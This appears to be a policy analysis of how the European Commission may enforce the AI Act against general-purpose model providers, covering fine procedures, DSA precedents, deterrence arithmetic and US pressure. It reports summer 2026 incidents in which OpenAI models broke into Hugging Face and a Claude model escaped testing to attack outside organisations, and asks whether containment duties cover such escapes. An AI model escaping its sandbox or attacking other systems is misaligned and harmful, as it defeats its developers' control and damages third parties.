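The European Commission set the procedure for fines in an implementing regulation it adopted in July 2026. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each new request or procedural step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

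The same regulation also lets the Commission act much faster. Before it opens proceedings, it can order urgent interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence points to a breach. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

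According to PPC Land, full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. The delay matters little for the leading developers, because they have replaced most of those models.

### Is the maximum lower for refusing information?

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for all four grounds, including ignoring an information request and giving misleading answers. The law firm Freshfields reads the article the same way. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access to a model. Those figures instead match Article 99 of the Act, which covers companies that give misleading information to national authorities or notified bodies.

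If the maximum fine were lower for withholding evidence than for breaching safety duties, a company that had breached those duties might do better to withhold the evidence. Setting the same maximum for both reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, because the Commission must consider how serious each breach is and would probably treat a missing document more leniently than a dangerous model.

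Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but it only gives the Commission the power to impose fines. On a literal reading, the Commission can't charge a provider more for each day it refuses to hand over a document.

### How long the DSA cases took

The DSA is the best guide to how the Commission will behave, because the Commission enforces it directly against some of the companies that also provide AI models. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, that December.

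The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three transparency breaches. Its main complaint was that X's blue checkmarks, which users can buy, involved "deceptive design practices" and exposed people to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). X also gave researchers too little information in its advertising archive to detect scams, and banned them from accessing public data, according to a Japanese summary (誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*). The Commission has not yet decided the part of the case about disinformation.

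The table lists the outcomes since the DSA began to apply. Most dates come from the European Commission's enforcement log, last updated on 6 November 2026.

| Company | Case opened | Outcome | Date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (TikTok Lite) | April 2024 | Binding commitments | August 2024 | 3 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Binding commitments on part of the case | June 2025 | 15 |
| X | December 2023 | €120 million fine | December 2025 | 24 |
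| TikTok (advertising) | February 2024 | Binding commitments | December 2025 | 22 |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million fine | May 2026 | 19 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million fine | July 2026 | 28 |
| Meta (reporting illegal posts) | April 2024 | Pledge to change, no fine | November 2026 | 31 |

The Commission had opened cases against 12 companies and fined three of them. The share fined will probably rise, since the Commission opened the cases against Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com only this year. On 3 December it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, in proceedings that began in April 2024 (the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

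The Commission took two years on average to issue the three fines. More than half of that time passed after it had sent the company its preliminary findings. In X's case, this was 17 of the 24 months. The AI Act's short deadline for replies therefore won't shorten cases much unless the Commission also decides faster after receiving them.

A fine doesn't end the breach either. The Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its breaches seven months after the fine (Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026), and Temu's plan five months after its fine. Temu then got four more months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026), so the first evidence of improvement is due about 28 months after the case opened.

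The Commission got its quickest result when it threatened immediate action. In April 2024 it told TikTok it intended to order interim measures against TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and the Commission made TikTok's commitments binding that August. Removing one feature of a new app is a much smaller step than withdrawing an advanced AI model, but the case suggests that the Commission's new interim powers could matter more than its power to fine.

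The fines have been well below the DSA's maximum of 6% of worldwide turnover. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that AliExpress received the largest, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products. Its parent company, Alibaba, has annual revenue of more than €100 billion. If the maximum is calculated on that revenue, the fine was less than a tenth of the maximum.

Grok is a harder test of the DSA. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 after X's users prompted the chatbot to undress people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexualised images of children and asks what anyone can expect of the Commission in more contested cases if it can't enforce the law properly in this one. By early November the log listed no preliminary findings.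 Most failures under the GPAI Code would be far more contested. Few people dispute that such images are harmful, but experts disagree about how to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

### The AI Act's first months

For the first year after the duties began to apply in August 2025, the AI Office could only talk to providers. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about how companies assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says the Commission would continue them after August 2026, and if anything intensify them. The Commission would use its formal powers where the dialogues weren't enough.

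Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested this approach. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic, one of its Claude models also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of GPAI models on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the providers. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

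OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about the summer incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October. According to Uuk, the Office asked for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Euronews had described the companies as under investigation since October, which is true in the ordinary sense of the word, but the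 Commission had not taken the formal step that can lead to a fine.

The Commission opened its DSA case against X four months after the DSA's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. Opening a case against an AI provider in January 2027 would be about as fast, since that is five months after the Commission gained its powers over AI providers. If that case took as long as the three that led to DSA fines, the Commission would impose a fine between August 2028 and May 2029. OpenAI and Anthropic will have replaced the models involved several times by then.

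### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The main legal obstacle to punishing anyone for the summer's incidents is the Act's exemption for research, which may put testing out of the Commission's reach. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question when it first reported the October requests, and lawyers have since argued that the exemption does apply.

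They argue that, under Article 2, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. The definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Both incidents happened during tests. If the models were not yet on the market, the companies had no duties under the Act for those models, and so breached none.

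Bloomberg's sources described the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Its best support is Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. It would be hard to explain why the legislators included development if nothing before release counted. According to the European Commission, a provider that knows a model will be among the most advanced must also report it while still developing it, so at least one duty can begin before the model is on sale.

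A company could reply that "development" refers to how a model was built, such as the data it learned from, and that the duty to consider this begins only when the model goes on sale. That reading is possible but strange for a safety law, since a company can't prevent a model from escaping during testing by assessing the risk afterwards.

The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that limit probably doesn't help the Commission when a model breaks into another company's servers. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial that someone runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and nobody planned these break-ins.

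The facts may matter more than these arguments. The exemption applies only before release, so it wouldn't cover tests on any of the models that customers could already buy. The Commission also has to show a systemic risk at EU level, which would explain why it asked whether the incidents had affected organisations in the EU. Hugging Face is an American company, but the November open letter to EU leaders said AI systems had attacked European IT systems too.

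The Commission seems to have the better argument when the model was later released, but a much weaker one when it never was. Even if a court agreed with the Commission, Article 101 would allow it to fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the company could argue that it reasonably believed the exemption applied. The most alarming incidents of the year may therefore be a poor choice for the first fine. A fine for a late or inadequate Model Report on a released model would be easier to defend in court.

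### Is the maximum fine enough to deter?

An AI company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year takes in €100 million a day. The most the Commission could fine it is 3% of its annual turnover, or €1.095 billion, which is about eleven days' revenue.

The company won't expect to pay that much, because it may not be fined at all. The Commission has fined a quarter of the companies it has investigated under the DSA. If the AI company puts its own chance of a fine at 25%, its expected fine is about €274 million, or less than three days' revenue. This estimate is high, because it assumes that the breach is discovered and that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be €27 million, which the company earns in under seven hours.

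Suppose the company is about to release a model that would add 10% to its revenue, or €10 million a day, and that making the model safe enough would delay the release. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for the delay to be the cheaper choice.

| Delay | Revenue lost | Chance of the maximum fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | €140 million | 13% |
| 30 days | €300 million | 27% |
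| 90 days | €900 million | 82% |
| 120 days | €1.2 billion | Over 100% |

A 25% chance of the maximum fine is enough to justify a delay of about 27 days, but no fine the Act allows would justify a four-month delay. The 10% figure is an assumption. It could be much higher for a company whose customers switch to whichever model is best, and it would be much lower for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Christoph estimates that Alphabet's maximum fine would exceed €9 billion, and a delay to one AI model is unlikely to cost the company that much.

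The maximum fine rises as a company grows, because it depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which would normally mean the year before the decision, not the year of the breach. If the company doubles its revenue every year and the case takes two years, the maximum fine would equal about 22 days of its revenue at the time of the breach. The company would also have had two years to profit from the model before paying.

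Restricting access to the EU market would change the calculation more than any of these factors. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of the company's revenue, or €20 million a day. If the Commission blocked the new model's EU release for 180 days, customers there could keep using the old one, and the company would lose only the additional revenue from the new model, about €360 million. If the Commission instead recalled a model that all the company's products already relied on, the loss over the same period could reach €3.6 billion, more than three times the maximum fine. Even a 5% chance of such a recall would add €180 million to the expected cost. Together with the 25% chance of the maximum fine, that would justify delaying the release by about 45 days.

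The Commission would find it very hard to order a recall, because that would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model. Blocking a model before release would hurt far fewer customers. But providers can deliver their Model Reports as late as the day of release, so the Commission would often have to act on incomplete information.

For the cheap promises, such as sending a report on time, even a small chance of a modest fine is reason enough to comply.

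OpenAI may soon have more at stake because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of annual turnover, but it covers the risks a service poses to its users and to society, so it isn't an obvious tool against a model that escapes from a laboratory.

### Pressure from Washington and within Europe

The United States government opposes European fines on American technology companies. In July the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. President Trump then accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to its DSA fine, arguing that the Commission had tried to extend its authority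 to American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". A provider could make a similar objection under the AI Act if its model escaped from an American laboratory and attacked an American company.

The Commission told Cook and Chan that it had a "sovereign right" to make such laws and didn't expect the case to affect trade talks. Its decisions partly support this. It fined X and announced the Google fine while Trump was in office, and it issued its latest findings against Meta this month. But the two largest DSA fines went to AliExpress and Temu, which are Chinese-owned, and Meta avoided a fine in November by promising to make illegal posts easier to report (CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*, 2026). Three fines are too few to show bias, and unsafe goods on a marketplace are easier to prove than most failures of a social network.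 American pressure could also affect how quickly the Commission moves, however, which would be hard to see from outside.

The pressure may ease somewhat. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, according to Uuk. But Trump still controls most of American trade policy, so he can carry out his threats.

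Europeans who worry about competitiveness have had more success in delaying parts of the Act than in weakening its enforcement against providers of AI models. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed to simplify the rules, postponed the duties on high-risk systems, but legislators kept the August 2026 date for enforcement against GPAI providers. European businesses are also divided. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that Europe had met the Hugging Face incident with silence. Small companies mostly buy advanced models from others, so they bear some of the risk if the models are unsafe but pay little of the cost of making them safer.

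Campaigners want the Commission to act soon. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups asked it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve", and the November open letter called for every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the earlier appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

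If Bloomberg's report is right, the Commission will open its first cases before 2 February 2027, six months after enforcement starts, against two companies that signed the code and had already given the Commission documents voluntarily. It would be odd if Meta, which refused to sign, received less attention. The Commission can avoid this by asking Meta equally detailed questions about its released models, which the research exemption does not cover.
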